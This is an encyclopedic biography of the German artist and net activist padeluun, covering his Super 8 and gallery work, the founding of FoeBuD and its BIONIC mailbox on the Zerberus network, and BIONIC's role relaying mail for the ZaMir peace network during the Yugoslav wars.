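# padeluun: artist, mailbox pioneer and co-founder of Digitalcourage

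## From punk and Super 8 film to a gallery in Bielefeld

padeluun is a German artist and net activist who works between Bielefeld and Berlin and writes his name in lower case. He is best known as co-founder, with the artist Rena Tangens, of the digital rights association Digitalcourage, which the two started in Bielefeld in 1987 under the name FoeBuD and of which he is now artistic lead. C3VOC's *padeluun*, a speaker biography for a hackers' gathering in 2023, adds a seat on the jury of the BigBrotherAwards, the German negative prizes for privacy offenders, and three years as an expert on the German parliament's study commission on the internet and digital society. He came to computers from performance and film, by way of punk.

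*padeluun*, a short biography from Western Front, an artist-run centre in Vancouver that later hosted him, places him in the Düsseldorf punk and new wave scenes of the 1970s. Besides performance and video, he practised correspondence art, in which artists send each other things by post. The explanation for why he left punk comes from his own recollection. *Avantgarde der Computernutzung* (Erdogan, 2021), a history of hackers in the two German states, draws on a 2009 interview in which he complained that punks had been too "cool" to touch computers and in general did too little. He found the hackers he met in the mid-1980s curious and keen to get on with things. He was speaking more than twenty years later, and his judgement is a little hard on punk, given what he had gained from the West Berlin scene in 1981.

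At some point he also belonged to Minus Delta t, a performance group that Mike Hentz, Chrislo Haas and Karl Dudesek founded in Zurich in 1978. The group worked collectively, used whatever media it could get, and provoked its audiences into taking part, occasionally by throwing punches. Hochschule Mainz's history of the group, *Minus Delta T (1978-1988)*, lists him among almost a dozen temporary members, without dates or a role. It does not link him to the group's most famous action, the Bangkok Project, in which the group transported a five-tonne stone from Wales to Asia between 1982 and 1984 and paid part of the cost by selling "art shares".

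The project that looks most like padeluun's later work began in January 1981, when he called on people in West Berlin to hand in their own Super 8 films at the Café Mitropa. Super 8 was a cheap amateur film format that needed hardly any training, and the films that young West Berliners shot on it ran in bars, at concerts and sometimes on the Berlin Wall. Many filmmakers responded. padeluun took the result, *Alle Macht der Super8* ("All Power to Super 8"), on tour through West Germany, Austria and Switzerland, with nine hours of film and 400 marks from the welfare office. Both figures come from a sympathetic source, Digitalcourage's *Alle Macht der Super8*, the sales text for a DVD in the association's own shop.

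Most of the programme is lost. When enthusiasts tried to reconstruct it for a punk congress in 2004, they found that few of the filmmakers had kept their work in order and that many films were gone for good. The DVD has twelve of the films, about 95 minutes of the original nine hours. padeluun's contribution, *Don't Forget to Leave the Highway*, consists of three films lasting seven or eight minutes in total: a motorway drive from Berlin to Freiburg, a visit to a factory and a collage on a wall. He also appears in Knut Hoffmeister's *Deutschland* (1980), which shows his two-minute performance on the Kurfürstendamm, West Berlin's grand shopping street, and the police custody that followed.

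The congress's film list, *Die Filme im Überblick* (2004), reprints a remark padeluun made to the Berlin magazine *zitty* about a film in the programme by Christoph Doering, which did not appeal to him in the least. He complained that Doering had used a script, which he thought stylistically reactionary, and that, even worse, the film had content. He was probably at least half joking. He still showed the film. He had fixed the format and the place of delivery, and then showed whatever people brought instead of picking works by taste. This is only one example, and he may well have turned other films away, but it fits the idea that he and Tangens worked out a few years later.

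### Art d'Ameublement and frame design

In 1984 the two started Art d'Ameublement, an art project and gallery in Bielefeld. Two biographies of Tangens, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Rena Tangens* and IMA's *Rena Tangens*, name the French composer Erik Satie as the inspiration. Satie (1866–1925) coined the phrase *musique d'ameublement*, or furniture music, for music that would add to the mood of a room, as a chair or wallpaper does, without being the reason anyone came. In 1920 he and the composer Darius Milhaud tried it during the intervals of a play at a Paris gallery. Musicians placed around the room repeated short phrases, and the programme asked the audience to ignore them. People sat down and listened anyway, and by Milhaud's account Satie went around urging them to talk and walk about.

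Tangens and padeluun took from Satie the wish to move the artwork out of the centre of attention. But Satie still decided what the musicians played, and his audience had to accept his choice. According to Erdogan, Tangens and padeluun thought of art as an interior that other people could help to arrange. They call the resulting practice "frame design". The artist builds the setting in which other people act and leaves the content to them. The Heinrich Böll Foundation writes in its biography of Tangens that she went on to apply the concept to technology and political change. Since the concept appears there and the project belonged to both of them, there is no good reason to credit frame design to padeluun alone.

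A sculptor, a curator and a frame designer would each work with a table differently. The sculptor decides its shape, and the work is complete when it leaves the studio. The curator chooses finished tables to borrow and decides which should stand next to which. The frame designer puts a table in a room and decides how many chairs it needs, who gets a key and whether anyone may speak without an invitation. The result then depends on people the artist does not control. The fair way to judge the work is therefore by whether those people did something there that they would not have done elsewhere, and if they did, the artist cannot claim all the credit.

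In practice frame design and curating overlap. Someone who sends out an open call is designing a frame, but selecting from the submissions is curating. Another obvious objection is that the idea is too broad, since it also covers a landlord who furnishes rooms for tenants and whoever sets the opening hours of a youth club. If they are all frame designers, calling the activity art adds very little. Tangens and padeluun could best answer that they chose their arrangements for what these would let people do, and that others can criticise those choices as they would a badly built stage. That makes frame design a recognisable craft, but doesn't settle whether it is art.

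In 1985 the gallery hosted an event called *Interregionale Mehrwertvorstellung*. The title is an untranslatable pun. *Mehrwert* means both Marx's surplus value and the "added value" in the German sales tax, and *Vorstellung* can mean a show, an introduction or a notion. Tangens and padeluun had been asking themselves where art was heading, which had led them to computers. Their guests included members of the Chaos Computer Club, a Hamburg-based hackers' association that had become famous the year before for hacking Btx, the post office's online service.

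Erdogan, who relies here on an essay by the two artists, calls the event an exhibition and writes that they "also" invited members of the club. This doesn't establish that the hackers were themselves exhibits, a difference that matters for frame design. Exhibiting them would have made them material in somebody else's work, which is the old kind of art with living objects. If they instead came as guests, and did and said what they liked, they would fit the new kind exactly. They might not even have noticed any art, since a well-made frame feels to a guest much like good hospitality.

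The political demands came from the guests. In the first issue of its magazine, in 1984, the club had proclaimed a "new" human right to the free and uncontrolled exchange of information across the world, and had called the computer the most important new medium. Nothing in Erdogan's account suggests that the hosts made demands of their own. The evidence therefore best supports describing the event as hospitality, and it was art only for someone who already accepts frame design as art. It most clearly affected the two people who had designed the frame. Erdogan writes that after the exhibition they decided to become active in computing themselves, and within two years they had an association for it.

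Tangens and padeluun kept working as artists, and in the autumn of 1988 they travelled through Canada on a grant for foreign visiting artists. They stayed at Plug In in Winnipeg and at the Banff Centre for the Arts, and were in residence at Western Front in Vancouver from 23 October to 22 November. They appeared there as Art d'Ameublement Pour Les Bourgeois Nouveaux, roughly "furnishing art for the new middle classes". According to Western Front's *Rena Tangens and padeluun in Residence*, they developed work with video, performance, computers and cooking. Cooking fitted in with their art, which consisted of having people round.

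During the stay they took part in "Computer Art Versus the State", which the centre's page on the residency describes as a talk by the duo. The more exact record of the evening, Western Front's *Computer Art Versus the State*, describes a roundtable on 2 November with two further speakers, Robert Richardson and Stacey Spiegel. It opened a conference on digital technology and the arts, and the conference papers then served as working papers for an international festival on computers in culture and everyday life. The title alone does not show what padeluun argued, or whether he chose it, but in West Germany the state was a practical obstacle for anyone who tried to connect a computer to a telephone.

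### Mailboxes, modems and the post office

Many of the West German hackers valued a home computer mainly for what it could do over a telephone line. A mailbox, as they called it, was a computer, often in somebody's flat, that other computers could dial into. The Americans Ward Christensen and Randy Suess had written the first program of this kind in 1978. Callers used these bulletin board systems, as they were known in English, to post public notices, leave each other private messages and exchange files.

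To use a mailbox, a caller typically dialled its number on an ordinary telephone. Telephone lines of the time carried sound, so a modem (short for "modulator-demodulator") converted the computer's digital signals into sound, and a second modem at the other end converted them back. The simplest device was an acoustic coupler, into which the caller pressed the telephone receiver so that the machines exchanged tones through the earpiece and mouthpiece. The caller then typed a user name and password, read what was new, wrote replies and hung up. If the mailbox had only one line, the next caller could not get through until the previous one had hung up.

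In the United States people could buy whichever modem suited them. In West Germany the state post office, the Bundespost, also ran the telephones, and rules from 1971 let it decide which devices anyone could connect. Its monopoly went back to an 1892 law, which parliament extended to all telecommunications equipment in the late 1920s. The Bundespost's own equipment was expensive. According to Erdogan, who follows the historian Matthias Röhr on this point, it took little interest in improving its range of modems because it was planning a new digital network, ISDN. People used cheap foreign modems and home-made ones instead, although connecting them was illegal.

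The Chaos Computer Club published plans for the best known of these, the *Datenklo* or "data toilet", and warned that the post office prohibited it. The device was an acoustic coupler named after its rubber plumbing seal, which fit a telephone receiver perfectly. Reinhard Schrutzki, who ran one of the first mailboxes in Hamburg, operated illegally until he had bought an IBM computer for 8,000 marks and applied for an approved modem. He mocked postal officials for making him wait.

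A mailbox has to answer its own telephone, but the rules prohibited people from connecting their own equipment to the line. The hackers reasoned that a device that only lifted the receiver, with no electrical connection to the line, was no more illegal than a trained cat, and they called such devices *Tierchen* (little animals). The most admired one used a model railway. When the telephone rang, the locomotive set off and raised a small sandbag on a string, and it reversed to hang up.

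The monopoly existed partly because the Bundespost had to extend the network, finance itself and pay money into the federal budget. Its rules also protected German manufacturers from competition. Businesses, like the hackers, criticised the monopoly. They wanted lower prices and more flexibility, and as early as 1977 the computer maker Nixdorf had sent the economics ministry a study on the harm the monopoly did. Erdogan remarks that the hackers were close to the advocates of the free market on this point, although they wanted democratic communication and had no profits to defend. Parliament reformed the system in 1989 and 1994, but the monopoly did not end completely until 1996.

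Running or using a West German mailbox in the late 1980s was an expensive hobby. The operator often needed a second computer or telephone line, and callers paid for their time on the telephone, while local calls were free for Americans. Many called at night, when rates were lower. The system operator, or "sysop", organised the boards and could delete callers' messages. Hackers generally accepted this for illegal material, not least because they might otherwise lose the mailbox, but resented it when anything else was removed. Callers who fell out with their operator could dial another mailbox or, if they had the money and patience, set up their own.

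## Founding FoeBuD and running a mailbox without censorship

After the 1985 exhibition, a circle of people in Bielefeld wanted to keep meeting. According to *PrintLog* (2005), a FoeBuD newsletter that asked for donations, Tangens and padeluun started a series of events for them called Public Domain, and committed visitors to the series founded the association in 1987. The newsletter also describes the exhibition as one of the "Chaos Computer Club as a media artwork". This suggests that the hackers were more than guests, although the phrase was written twenty years later by people who knew how to tell a good story.

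Public Domain took place one Sunday a month in the Bunker Ulmenwall, a former air-raid shelter in Bielefeld. The name meant a public place for matters that concern everyone, and computer users also knew it as the term for software anybody may copy. At first the series attracted mainly people interested in computers and networks. By the summer of 2005 the association counted 139 events, and speakers had recently covered biometrics, family names and the media company Bertelsmann. *Rena Tangens*, a biography in the archive of the Berlin media art festival transmediale, names Tangens as the curator, so she probably did more than padeluun to choose the speakers.

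The association's full name was *Verein zur Förderung des öffentlichen bewegten und unbewegten Datenverkehrs*, or "association for the promotion of public moving and unmoving data traffic", which its founders shortened to FoeBuD. They were parodying Bundespost abbreviations such as "FeTAp mit GebAnz", short for *Fernsprechtischapparat mit Gebührenanzeiger*, a desk telephone that showed the cost of the call. The full name also sounds like traffic law, since German officials call parked cars "resting traffic", and data on a disk is similarly at rest until somebody fetches it. According to the newsletter, the association's serious aim was free communication and technology designed to be compatible with democracy.

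padeluun (2023), in *Vereinsgründung und Pflege*, the announcement of a talk on how to found an association and still have fun, calls the name "strange" and himself a co-founder. That is the right word. A German court normally registers an association only if it has at least seven members, so he and Tangens needed at least five other people.

### A mailbox with a weak operator

According to the newsletter, the idea of a mailbox soon grew out of the Public Domain meetings. Erdogan, citing a podcast interview, dates the decision to 1988, when Tangens and padeluun were travelling home from the Chaos Communication Congress, the Hamburg club's annual gathering. They agreed to pool their money for a computer, and were soon given one. Since the congress takes place after Christmas, their mailbox, BIONIC, probably went online in 1989. Some accounts give 1987, apparently using the year the association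 was founded.

BIONIC was running by late 1989, when the Chaos Computer Club's *Die Datenschleuder* (1989) printed its telephone number in a list of local groups. The entry also lists meetings every Tuesday evening, telephone hours on four afternoons a week and a postal address at the gallery.

The founders wanted to run BIONIC without censorship, so system operators would have limited rights and users would settle conflicts among themselves. An operator with full rights could delete an offensive post and end the argument. Under BIONIC's rule, other callers would have to answer the post, persuade its author to stop, or put up with it.

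Other operators rather enjoyed their position. Reinhard Schrutzki described his Hamburg mailbox as an inn in a global village, which made him the landlord. In Cologne, Jürgen Christ wrote his own mailbox program, named his mailbox The Underground Network Church Cologne, called himself Bishop and invited callers to confess. Strangers did tell him personal things, and they had to rely on his discretion to keep them secret. Callers had even less say on the Btx online service. The Bundespost blocked some of its pages, and Erdogan reports that the Chaos Computer Club complained in 1985 that the new media allowed censorship "at the push of a button".

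The weakness of BIONIC's rule was that the operators still controlled the computer. Tangens and padeluun sat at the terminal every day to check that everything was working, and they could also have shut the mailbox down. It helped a little that an association ran the mailbox, because its members could elect a different board. Callers who were not members had to trust the operators to keep the rule.

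The far right would have been a hard test for the rule. Neo-Nazis began using West German mailboxes at the end of the 1980s, and according to Erdogan, the scene could not agree on what to do about them. Most operators put free speech first and rejected censorship. But the scene also leaned heavily to the left, and mailboxes banned extremists from writing or threw them out, especially on networks set up for left-wing and environmental groups. In the 1990s the far right built its own network, the Thule-Netz. The social scientist Thomas Pfeiffer believes its founders modelled it on left-wing German mailboxes as well as American ones.

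Erdogan's discussion gives no example from BIONIC, so it is unclear whether the users there ever settled such a case. Even in principle, the rule protects an unpopular caller much better from a high-handed operator than from a like-minded crowd, which a mailbox full of left-wing activists can easily become. If the callers jointly drive somebody out, no operator has censored anything, but the effect on that person is nearly the same.

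### How Zerberus carried the mail

BIONIC was a single computer in Bielefeld. Its program, Zerberus, also connected it to other mailboxes by a method called "store and forward". Suppose a caller in Bielefeld wanted to write to the editors of *Die Datenschleuder*, whose address in 1989 was DS-RED@CHAOS-HH.ZER (the recipient, the Hamburg mailbox and an ending for the Zerberus network). The caller dialled BIONIC at the local rate, typed the letter and hung up, and BIONIC stored the letter.

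The mailboxes dialled each other at night, when calls were cheaper, and exchanged the messages that had collected during the day. BIONIC could deliver the letter directly to Hamburg or send it to a mailbox in between, which passed it on in a later call. The editors found it the next time they dialled their own mailbox. Messages for public boards travelled the same way, except that every mailbox carrying the board kept a copy for its callers.

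The entry in *Die Datenschleuder* gives BIONIC's speed as 1,200 or 2,400 bits per second. Each character took ten bits, so the higher speed was 240 characters a second, and a ten-minute call could carry about 144,000 characters, or some seventy typed pages. One long-distance call at the night rate could therefore serve everybody who used the mailbox. However, even a short question and its answer could easily take two nights.

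Privacy was a bigger problem. A private letter might be stored on several mailboxes' disks before it arrived, and if BIONIC's operators promised not to read it, that promise did not bind operators in Hamburg. Since July 1989 the authorities had also been able to order any operator of a telecommunications system for public use, no longer just the Bundespost, to hand over messages and allow surveillance. Operators had to keep security-vetted staff ready for this or risk a fine of up to 30,000 marks. Anybody who revealed the surveillance could go to prison for up to two years.

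Writing in *Die Datenschleuder*, Jochen Riess of an institute for the social effects of information technology pointed out that for a mailbox run by one or two people, this meant the domestic intelligence service would in effect be vetting the operators themselves. He also warned that the authorities could demand past connection data. He seems to have overstated this, since the text of the law, which the magazine printed in the same issue, limits such information to the time after the order. It sets no such limit for the messages themselves.

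It was unclear whether the law applied to BIONIC. The post ministry told mailbox operators in Bremen that it did not apply to them, because a mailbox, even as part of a network, was not technically a "switching facility". The ministry added that it could not have registered so many mailboxes even if it had wanted to. But the law referred more broadly to telecommunications systems, so a careful operator would not have relied on the ministry's reading. A legal analysis for GeoNet, a commercial mailbox company, recommended that operators store messages in encrypted form.

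FoeBuD states that the network encrypted all personal messages, but does not say at what point or who held the keys. Those details determine whether a mailbox operator could read the messages. If the mailbox encrypts a message in order to store it, an operator who looks through the disk or a police officer who seizes it finds only unreadable data. However, the program has still handled the readable text a moment earlier, and a determined operator could make it keep a copy. If the sender encrypts the message at home before dialling, no mailbox on the way ever has the readable text.

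The American program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) works in the safer way. In 1993 FoeBuD wrote the first German manual for it, which went through four editions and 12,000 copies. PGP encrypts only the content of a message, so an operator could still see who was writing to whom.

### Who made what

This does not show that padeluun was a programmer. Other people must have written the original Zerberus program, because work on it began in 1984, before the exhibition that turned him and Tangens towards computers. IMA's biography of Tangens places her in the development team but does not name the other members, and the transmediale biography dates her work on Zerberus and BIONIC from 1989. A company, Zerberus GmbH, later maintained the software.

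padeluun's part is easier to see in the running of the mailbox and in explaining it to others. Erdogan writes that he and Tangens published a handbook on mailbox software and noticed in the process how hard the jargon was. They then set about explaining mailboxes to people without technical knowledge, and began with encryption. Technology as such did not interest them much as a topic of conversation. They wanted the network to carry "sensible" content.

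In 1990 the Zerberus network consisted of about 80 mailboxes with their own operators, and BIONIC was one of these. Erdogan also calls it "their" network, which gives the two of them too much credit. The network was originally named after the software, but changed its name to Z-Netz when other programs using the same transfer method became available.

Other networks, including the CL-Netz and SoliNet, used the same mailboxes and needed no computers of their own. They consisted of additional boards, which the mailboxes exchanged in their calls along with everything else. The CL-Netz, formed in 1991 from two older networks, served peace, human rights and environmental groups. Amnesty International's urgent appeals had gone out this way since 1989. For the first few years a volunteer had to type them in from paper, although Amnesty already had them on a computer.

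Some of the people these networks hoped to win over were unimpressed. Burkhard Luber, a peace activist who ran a mailbox in Cologne, found Zerberus awkward to use and thought it reached too few places. He asked why anyone needed a German system that reinvented the wheel. In 1990 a spokesman for Katalyse, an environmental group also in Cologne, complained that people were sending "rubbish" through the whole country and consuming it as they would television. But the Greens and the conservation group BUND had set up their own Zerberus mailboxes in 1989. That spring, a research institute in Freiburg and the group Robin Wood were already exchanging environmental data with organisations in the Soviet Union.

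### The end of the mailboxes

The CL-Netz was largest around 1996, when callers could reach it through more than 200 mailboxes. Internet access then became easy to get in Germany, and the callers gradually left. Zerberus GmbH closed in 1999, and by 2005 fewer than a dozen of the dial-up mailboxes were left. The people who ran the CL-Netz announced in 2015 that they would stop taking new contributions, because the political benefit no longer justified the time and money.

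padeluun's verdict on this period appears in C3VOC's speaker biography of 2023, a text in the third person of the kind that speakers usually supply themselves. He and Tangens, it runs, developed ideas about how communication can succeed and "failed grandly" in the face of the "internet corporations" and their concentrated financial power. The corporations had the money to destroy communication but were too clueless to build anything useful.

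The mailboxes emptied in the late 1990s, when the internet was better at several things people wanted. A user could open a page on another continent at once, with pictures, without waiting for the mailboxes' nightly calls. Money also mattered, because volunteers gave their evenings to the mailboxes and often paid for the equipment themselves, while a company with investors could lose money for years to win customers. But money explains the timing poorly. Google was a new company then and Facebook did not exist. There were already large commercial providers, but the internet they were selling had come largely out of publicly funded research.

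The mailbox networks also made mistakes. For years the people behind the CL-Netz rejected the internet as too expensive and too hard to control. They had a point about the expense at the time, but by the end of the decade newer political sites had overtaken them. Mailboxes had never been easy to use either. In 1989 the magazine *Happy Computer* complained that users had to learn new commands for every system, with "s" for search in one, "f" in another and "r" in a third.

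padeluun's charge that the corporations built nothing useful is hard to defend, since even political groups found other ways to network online and stopped needing the mailboxes. He is more convincing if he means the later platforms, where a single company owns the computers and can delete what it likes. BIONIC was meant to deny its operators that power. But its rules probably wouldn't have worked on that scale, however much money the association had, because people who meet every Tuesday evening can settle a quarrel far more easily than a million strangers can.

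## The ZaMir network in the Yugoslav wars

From the end of 1993, BIONIC relayed the mail of ZaMir ("for peace"), a network of mailboxes for peace groups in Zagreb, Belgrade and, later, besieged Sarajevo. Store and forward made the German mailboxes slow, but it was an advantage in Yugoslavia because the war was wrecking the telephone network. padeluun and Tangens looked after the relay, but other people had started the network and did most of the work.

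Croatia and Slovenia declared independence in June 1991, and by autumn it was nearly impossible to telephone Belgrade from Zagreb. Jankovic (2003), who helped start the Antiwar Campaign in Zagreb, recalls that it was soon easier to reach somebody in Germany than in Bosnia. Accounts differ on who cut the lines. *Electronic Pony Express Handles Balkans Mail* (Miller, 1995), a Los Angeles Times report, blames the Croatian government. *Use of Pre-web Computer Networks to Give Information About the Attacks* (Brautović, Antić Brautović and John, 2022) describes a campaign by the Yugoslav army and the federal government to isolate Croatia. Both could be true, since Miller was referring to calls to Serbia and the 2022 paper mainly to Croatia's links with the rest of the world.

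In October 1991, War Resisters International and other pacifist organisations began relaying faxes for the peace groups. To reach Belgrade, a group in Zagreb sent its fax to volunteers in a country that still had good lines to both cities, and they sent it on. This helped, but it was expensive and the copies were hard to read, according to Horvitz's *Final Report* (1996), an account of the network for one of its funders.

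Eric Bachman, an American conscientious objector of the Vietnam era, had lived in Germany since 1969 and taught nonviolent conflict resolution. He noticed that the surviving phone lines were only overloaded, and that calls usually got through after midnight, when a computer could make them. In *ZaMir*, a history he finished in January 1996, Bachman (2005) writes that the project started badly. He installed modems in four cities in the winter of 1991–92 and relied on existing mailboxes to carry the mail, but their operators were overworked and the lines were poor. Wam Kat, a Dutch activist who joined the Zagreb group in 1992, dialled a network in London directly, which was fast but very expensive and did not help people in Serbia.

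In July 1992 the Antiwar Campaign in Zagreb and the Center for Antiwar Action in Belgrade therefore set up their own mailboxes with Bachman's help. The Zagreb group borrowed a computer from a Dutch volunteer. Bachman told the Guardian that the group could use the fax line for a couple of hours after midnight (Slavin 1996, *Bosnia calling*). That December the hard disk crashed while the operator was travelling. Nobody else knew how to restart the system, and Zagreb was offline for about four weeks.

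### A letter from Zagreb to Belgrade

An activist in Zagreb writing to a friend in Belgrade in 1995 would type the letter on her own computer without occupying the telephone line. Her program would pack it into a file with her other mail, dial the Zagreb mailbox, exchange the file for her incoming messages and hang up. BIONIC, in Bielefeld, would dial Zagreb to collect the letter and pass it to the Belgrade mailbox in a separate call, so Zagreb never had to connect to Belgrade directly. Her friend would then fetch it with a local call. Until the end of 1993 a mailbox in Vienna had relayed the mail, but BIONIC had a more reliable connection and exchanged mail with the internet more often.

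The network's leaflet, *ZaMir Transnational Net* (1995), gave a delivery time of 2 to 4 hours. *Balkan Online*, Gessen's November 1995 report for Wired, gave 4 to 48 hours, for cities that had been six hours apart by car. A message Gessen sent from Zagreb to announce a visit to Belgrade took three days, arriving after Gessen did.

The network could use old equipment because it carried so little data. In 1993 each mailbox exchanged about 500 kilobytes a day. Some of Belgrade's international connections ran at no more than 100 characters a second, but even they could transfer a day's traffic in less than an hour and a half. The computer that Bachman installed in Belgrade in September 1992 had a 170-megabyte disk, which could in principle hold most of a year's mail.

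The bigger bottleneck was the local telephone line. Bachman estimated that one line could serve at most 50 people who read and wrote while connected, but 100 to 200 who worked offline and made short calls. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so 200 callers would get about seven minutes each, enough to exchange a file but too little to read the news while connected. Even so, a man in Sarajevo told one of Gessen's friends that he had tried to connect 400 times in a day.

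### Six mailboxes

In the summer of 1993 the network had about 500 users, three quarters of them in Belgrade, where people had few other electronic links to the outside world. It then expanded to four more cities. The user figures below come from Horvitz and the line counts from Bachman.

| City | Start | Users at the end of 1995 | Lines for callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb | July 1992 | 365 | 3 |
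| Belgrade | July 1992 | 685 | 1, shared with the relay |
| Ljubljana | February 1994 | 67 | 2 |
| Sarajevo | March 1994 | 875 | 3 |
| Pristina | October 1994 | 59 | 1 |
| Tuzla | March 1995 | 475 | 3 |

Sarajevo was the hardest to connect. Bachman waited several weeks for a United Nations flight and landed at the end of February 1994 with a notebook computer and a modem. He tried a satellite telephone, but it could not carry modem traffic in both directions at once. The Swiss telephone company had just set up satellite lines to the city, so a mailbox in Geneva belonging to a council of aid agencies could dial in and pass the mail on to BIONIC. The system was running after three weeks.

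When the Geneva mailbox closed at the end of 1994, the Zagreb mailbox took over the calls. Its computer dialled Sarajevo up to 20 times, waited 20 minutes and tried again. Electricity was just as unreliable, and Sarajevo sometimes had none for weeks. An aid agency shared its generator during office hours until the agency moved out of the building. Bachman then crossed Mount Igman at night to get two lorry batteries, which could run the mailbox for 10 to 15 hours.

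The Christian Science Monitor's *A Few Bytes Go a Long Way in Bosnia* (April 1995) describes about 500 users competing for the single line in Sarajevo. Two more lines for callers were in service by the end of the year, and by March 1996 Slavin counted 1,100 users. The Belgrade group, by contrast, had still not managed to buy a second line after three and a half years, and its only line was usually busy.

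### Who built it and who paid

*Internet keeps Yugoslavs connected to global village*, a Reuters dispatch of January 1995, placed the origin of ZaMir in a "dimly-lit basement" in Bielefeld. Bachman objected to how the article distributed the credit. In his annotations to the text, he pointed out that people in the region had done most of the work, under wartime conditions, and asked whether Bielefeld was "at the center of the universe". Bielefeld was more or less the center for ZaMir's mail, however, and Bachman's own history calls BIONIC the central server.

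Accounts of how the network started differ. Slavin calls it Bachman's brainchild. Monoskop's *Zamir*, an entry in an online arts encyclopedia, names Bachman, Kat and two activists from Zagreb, Srdjan Dvornik and Ognjen Tus. Bachman writes that he acted at the suggestion of peace groups in Ljubljana, Zagreb and Belgrade. Jankovic, who belonged to one of these groups, writes that Bachman brought them the idea of e-mail. Probably the groups asked for a way to stay in touch and Bachman proposed the technology. Bachman and the leaflet date the start to July 1992, Gessen and Monoskop to June. Slavin's date of June 1993 must be a mistake, because Monoskop lists an article on the subject in a Bielefeld newspaper from 20 July 1992.

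The best evidence for what padeluun did is in FoeBuD's *Communications Aid in the post Yugoslavia countries*, a report that Bachman wrote in January 1995. It thanks "padeluun and Rena from Bionic" for helping to solve several problems during the installation in Zagreb and Belgrade, so they were advising him well before the relay moved to Bielefeld. After the move, they ran the relay computer, which, according to Reuters, dialled the other mailboxes every hour.

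In *Zamir*, his 1996 history of the network, Skoric adds that padeluun and Tangens helped to organise Sarajevo On-Line, a ten-day exchange between the city's inhabitants and internet users in spring 1995. He doesn't explain how they helped, and the event had its own satellite link to Paris. He also calls them the programmers of Zerberus, but Bachman thanks the programmers separately. None of these accounts distinguishes padeluun's work from Tangens's, and Reuters quotes only Tangens.

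At first, peace groups in western Europe paid for the network. Bachman's list of donors includes the Heinrich Böll Foundation, two Swedish peace organisations and a Swiss group that wanted to abolish its country's army. Kat gave the proceeds of his *Zagreb Diary*. From late 1993, the financier George Soros's foundations paid for Bachman's work and much of the new equipment.

The Soros foundations refused to pay the telephone bills, however. Yugoslav telephone companies did not itemise calls, and the mailboxes shared lines with busy offices, so a donor could not tell whether it was paying for e-mail or for other calls. Robert Horvitz, a media consultant to the foundations, obtained $70,000 from the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation that Congress finances. He and Bachman then arranged for Bielefeld to place the calls on a separate line, installed in December 1993, which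 had its own bill. (Horvitz calls the relay ComLink, after another of the networks it served.) Calls from Germany to Zagreb also became cheaper than calls from Zagreb to Germany. Bielefeld was therefore at the centre of the network partly because of how calls were billed. The Christian Science Monitor puts the cost of the whole network in 1994 at less than $300,000.

### Letters, medicine and news

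Most people in Sarajevo who wanted to send a message had no modem, and many had no computer, so they came to the office to type. One regular visitor, Haris Hadzialic, described himself to Miller as a computer engineer without electricity or a telephone. He told the Independent that the network had given him his first contact in two years with his brother in Sweden (Daly 1995, *Electronic Pony Express bypasses walls of war*). While Daly was visiting, a message arrived from a man in San Francisco looking for a childhood friend, and a woman in the office knew whom to ask.

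Volunteers had to pass on incoming letters, some of which brought news of a death. In Sarajevo, a volunteer often telephoned the recipient and read the message aloud. Most telephones there worked only within their own neighbourhood, so it helped that Aleksandar Olujić, a 19-year-old refugee from the city who coordinated the letters from Belgrade, remembered which exchange served which district. He estimated that 1,000 people had exchanged 5,000 to 6,000 messages with friends and relatives in Sarajevo within a year.

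Other uses were more public. Skoric reports that Sarajevo's Koševo Hospital appealed for antibiotics over the network and received them. A Sarajevo news agency sent reports twice a day and, Horvitz believed, could not have survived without the income. In Croatia, human rights groups publicised the army's practice of evicting people to house its officers. Horvitz writes that the evictions seemed to have stopped, largely because of the publicity. He may be right, but he was reporting to the organisation that had paid the telephone bill, and he offers no evidence that rules out other causes.

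In 1993 activists also used the network to campaign for ten opposition politicians whom the Croatian government had arrested on charges of bombing their own offices. The government eventually released them. Croatian television complained that even an electronic network was now spreading propaganda against the state, but Dvornik told Miller that no government had otherwise reacted badly. This suggests that ZaMir was uncensored, though the authorities may not have worried about a network so few people read.

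The most popular story about the network was that a Sarajevan had asked for the computer game *Doom* and received software from all over the world. Reuters printed it and Skoric repeated it. Bachman tried and failed to find its source, and asked people to stop passing the story on.

### Did communication serve peace?

The argument for ZaMir was that governments had used the media to turn people against each other, so people needed a way to check what they were told. Bachman took up a proposal by an international physicians' organisation for a "trust link" between the two sides. Reuters quotes him as telling the newspaper *Die Zeit*, "We are building up a medium that brings people together."

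People on opposite sides had already been able to talk by computer, but it had not always brought them together. Brautović and colleagues studied Sezam, a Belgrade mailbox that Serbs, Croats and Slovenes were using in autumn 1991. Borislav Žugec, a telephone technician in besieged Vukovar, wrote about newborn babies in underground shelters, and readers in Slovenia and Croatia offered him comfort and help. He was murdered in the Ovčara massacre after Vukovar fell. A Belgrade journalist just back from Dubrovnik used the same mailbox to play down the army's shelling of the city. Users from all sides spread propaganda on mailing lists and other networks, with methods that one of the researchers compares to political trolling.

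ZaMir started with people who already opposed the war. This probably made for better conversations, but it also kept the network from reaching many of those who needed convincing. About 2,500 people used it at the end of 1995, in what had been a country of some 23 million. Miller found that peace activists, journalists and professionals who already knew computers dominated the network. None of its six mailboxes was in Serb-held Bosnia. The volunteers did extend its reach, and according to Slavin, four or five times as many people in Sarajevo used the network indirectly as had accounts. Kathryn Turnipseed and Cecilia Hansen-Poulsen also started Electronic Witches, a project to train women, many of whom had never touched a computer.

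Dvornik, who helped to run the Zagreb mailbox, thought it "more or less clear" that ZaMir's main function was communication with other countries. Its users did not mainly write across the front lines. Horvitz had set up boards where journalists from the different republics could talk to each other, but was disappointed by how few messages they posted. He suspected that people in the region were reluctant to reveal their opinions without knowing who would read them.

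Private mail carried less risk. Horvitz reports that the network transmitted and stored nearly all of it in encrypted form, so only the sender and recipient could read it. Encryption could not protect the letters of people who depended on volunteers to type them in or read them out over the telephone. Dvornik, who printed letters and posted them, could only promise not to read them. Horvitz also feared that the Serbian authorities would close the Pristina mailbox if they understood how much information about human rights violations in Kosovo it carried to the outside world.

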